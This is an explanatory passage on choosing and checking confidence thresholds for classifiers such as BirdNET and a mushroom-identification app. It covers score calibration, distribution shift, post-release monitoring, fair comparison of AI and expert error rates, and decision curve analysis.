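Ecologists often leave recorders in forests for weeks and use software to identify the birds recorded. The best-known program, BirdNET, recognises more than 6,000 species. It divides a recording into three-second segments and gives each species a "confidence score" between 0 and 1. Wood and Kahl explain in *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* (2024) that these scores aren't probabilities, although they look like them. A detection with a higher score is generally more likely to be right, but the probability that goes with a given score differs between species. Wood and Kahl recommend either having people review the detections at or above a chosen score or converting the scores to probabilities.

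Symes, Sugai and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic analysis with BirdNET and (almost) no coding*, explain how to do the conversion. For one species, the researcher extracts clips with a range of scores, listens to them and marks each detection as right or wrong. A statistics program then fits a curve of the form

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × score,

where *p* is the probability that a detection is right. Suppose the program finds that *a* is −2.8 and *b* is 7. For a probability of 90%, the left-hand side is about 2.2, so the score has to be (2.2 + 2.8)/7, or about 0.71. For 95% it has to be 0.82. For 99% it would have to be 1.06, and since scores stop at 1, no threshold can provide that much certainty for this species.

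Symes and colleagues checked 200 clips that BirdNET had labelled as Canada Geese and found that a label needed a score of 0.72 to have a 90% chance of being correct. All the clips came from one day and from sites within about 700 metres of each other, so the figure may not hold at other times or places. When a clip is too faint or noisy to judge, they advise, "if you aren't certain it's right, label it wrong". This rule tends to overstate BirdNET's errors, which is the safer mistake when the aim is to avoid false detections.

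In a much larger example, Clapp, Tingley and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Acoustic Data as Phenological Distributions*, used BirdNET on 18,568 hours of recordings from Olympic National Park in Washington state to study when birds are most vocal. Experts checked 200 clips for each of 29 species, which took about 160 hours. The score needed for a 95% probability of being right varied enormously:

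| Species | Score needed | Detections kept |
|---|---|---|
| Red-breasted Nuthatch | 0.022 | all 660,600 |
| Pacific Wren | 0.42 | 67% of 1.5 million |
| Townsend's Warbler | 0.872 | 6% of 818,191 |
| Rufous Hummingbird | 0.995 | 6 of 2,945 |
| Black-throated Gray Warbler | 1 | none of 220,160 |

A single threshold of 0.5 for every species would have rejected many correct nuthatch identifications and accepted many false warbler identifications. According to *Beyond Discrimination* (2026), people who use such software often choose their thresholds arbitrarily, and the checking needed to choose better ones is a serious bottleneck.

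These fitted thresholds are estimates and come with no guarantee. Even if all 200 clips for a species had been above the threshold and correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.5%. The clips alone therefore can't support a claim of 99.9% certainty, which would have to rely on the shape of the curve.

Researchers also have to decide what the percentage refers to. The BirdNET Team's software tool *birdnet_calc_threshold* offers two options. The first finds the score at which a single detection has the target probability of being right. The second finds the lowest score at which the detections kept meet that target on average. Suppose five detections have probabilities of 99%, 97%, 95%, 85% and 75%. With a target of 90%, the first option keeps three of them, while the second keeps all five because they average 90.2%. Only the first option fits the threshold formula, because the second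 lets easy detections make up for doubtful ones.

The best threshold also depends on the purpose. *Optimization of passive acoustic bird surveys* (2025) used recordings from 67 locations around the world. It found that thresholds of 0.1 to 0.3 worked best for finding individual calls, when missed calls and false ones counted equally, and about 0.5 worked best for describing which species live at a site. Clapp and colleagues accepted a 5% chance of error because they were counting hundreds or thousands of calls per species. But in a study of where a species lives, one false detection can make an empty site look occupied. *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* therefore recommends that someone check every species with ten or fewer detections, because such detections are often false. Bird records committees ask for more evidence of rare species for a similar reason.

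### When the cases change

A threshold's guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases and the system doesn't change. A new model version, a different camera or an unusual season can break these assumptions. In the example with 300 death caps, at most one in 100,000 photographed mushrooms would be a death cap that the app called edible. If death caps went from one photograph in 1,000 to one in 20, as might happen locally in an outbreak like California's, that limit would rise to one in 2,000, even though the app was no worse at recognising them.

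The same confidence score can also correspond to different levels of accuracy in different sets of recordings. Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, tested four bird-sound models on recordings from several places. They left out BirdNET because its training data overlapped with the test recordings. For one model, Perch v2, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 1.4 percentage points in one set of recordings to 22.5 in another.

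Adjusting a model's confidence scores with recordings from one place sometimes made them worse elsewhere. The model AudioProtoPNet was underconfident by about 1.2 points on one set of recordings. After Schwinger and colleagues adjusted its scores using a different set, it was underconfident by 12.4 points on the first. When they instead adjusted each species separately, using ten minutes of labelled recordings from the first set, the gap fell to 0.7 points. A little local data can therefore help more than a lot of data from elsewhere, although ten minutes is far too little to verify a very low error rate.

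A tester can look for such changes in the data already collected. Clapp and colleagues checked whether adding the date improved their prediction of which detections were right. It did for eight of the 29 species, so for those species the same score probably meant a different chance of being right at different times of year. In most cases, the 95% threshold removed the false detections responsible for this.

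Another check, which needs no new labels, is to give the model only things it cannot name correctly. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* tested a model that identifies 24 kinds of animal on recordings from the Zambezi Valley, where none of them live. Every identification had to be wrong, so a good model should have had low confidence in all of them. A tester could similarly show a mushroom app only species left out of its training and count how often it confidently named something.

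After release, the developer should have experts regularly check a random sample of the mushrooms the app has named. If the error rate has risen to 1%, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. If the rate is still 0.1%, the chance is 26%, so after a single mistake the developer should check a larger sample before deciding that the app has got worse. Complaints and hospital reports are useful warnings, but they can't replace the sample because they miss harmless mistakes. A sample of the mushrooms the app declined to name would also show whether it had become too cautious.

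### Comparing people and AI fairly

Experts and an AI should be tested on the same specimens. Giving both the same photographs shows which is better at reading photographs. To find out which would serve a cook better, the tester should give the expert the mushroom itself and the app whatever pictures a user would normally take. An AI could do better than the experts on the first test but worse on the second. The experts being tested shouldn't also set the ground truth, because their own mistakes would then count as correct.

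The model and the people it is compared with both need the option to abstain, and the tester should tell both how the test scores a wrong answer. A model that has to list five species can't show whether it would have declined to answer, and neither can a person taking a quiz that counts "don't know" as a mistake.

Even then, comparing one error rate with another can mislead if one side answers more often. The tester should compare selective risk over the whole range of coverage. Software with a confidence score provides this easily, because the tester can move the threshold after the test. For people, the tester has to ask how sure they are of each answer, including the ones they would normally keep to themselves. Suppose two equally skilled experts and an app produce these results:

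| Share of mushrooms named | Error rate of either expert | Error rate of the app |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

The experts are more accurate than the app at every level of coverage. But suppose the tester records only the names they would normally give, and the cautious expert names 40% of the mushrooms while the bold one names 80%. For every 100 mushrooms that each examines, they give a total of 120 names and get 3.4 wrong. Their pooled results show 60% coverage with an error rate of 2.8%, nearly twice the app's rate at that coverage. The app looks more accurate only because the experts use different thresholds.

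Detecting small differences in rare errors also takes a large test. If the experts make two mistakes in 1,000 answers and the app makes six in the same number, the app's observed error rate is three times as high. But if the two were equally accurate, the app would still make at least six of the eight mistakes about one time in seven by chance.

A tester can send an app unpublished photographs through an ordinary user account, with the questions people normally ask, just as a laboratory can hide test prints in fingerprint examiners' routine work.

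### Whether it is the right threshold

A system can meet its 99% threshold perfectly, and 99% can still be too strict or too lax for the harm a mistake does. Finding out takes evidence about costs as well as errors. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006 to evaluate medical prediction models, combines the two. It calculates

net benefit = (true positives)/*N* − (false positives)/*N* × *t*/(1 − *t*),

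where *N* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold for acting. At the radiologists' 2%, 49 unneeded biopsies cancel out one cancer found.

In this invented example, 50 in 1,000 women with suspicious mammograms have cancer, and a model estimates each woman's risk. The last two columns give the net benefit in cancers found per 1,000 women.

| Who has a biopsy | Cancers found | Unneeded biopsies | If one cancer is worth 49 biopsies | If one cancer is worth 9 biopsies |
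|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 950 | 30.6 | −55.6 |
| Risk above 2% | 49 | 351 | 41.8 | 10.0 |
| Risk above 10% | 42 | 108 | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2% cutoff finds seven more cancers than the 10% cutoff but leads to 243 more unneeded biopsies, or about 35 for each extra cancer found. It is therefore the better choice only for someone who would accept more than about 35 unneeded biopsies to find one more cancer now. A full decision curve repeats the calculation for every plausible value of *t*, moving the model's cutoff to match, and compares the result with doing biopsies on everyone and on no one. If the model is best across the whole range, people can agree to use it even if they disagree about how many unneeded biopsies are acceptable to find one cancer.

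The calculation doesn't show how many biopsies are worth doing to find one cancer, which also depends on how often biopsies cause complications, how much harm a delayed diagnosis does and what women prefer. For a mushroom app, the most important missing fact is probably whether people buy mushrooms from a shop or guess which wild ones are edible when the app declines to answer. A developer could randomly assign users to one of two thresholds that experts consider safe and ask afterwards what they ate.

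When the consequences of a threshold are hard to put into numbers, researchers can at least check whether their conclusions depend on it. When Clapp and colleagues raised the required probability from 95% to 99%, the estimated timing of the Townsend's Warbler's vocal season moved by several days, and the Pacific Wren had too little data left to estimate a season at all. The lower thresholds they tried all gave similar results for the wren, so 95% was a reasonable choice for that species.
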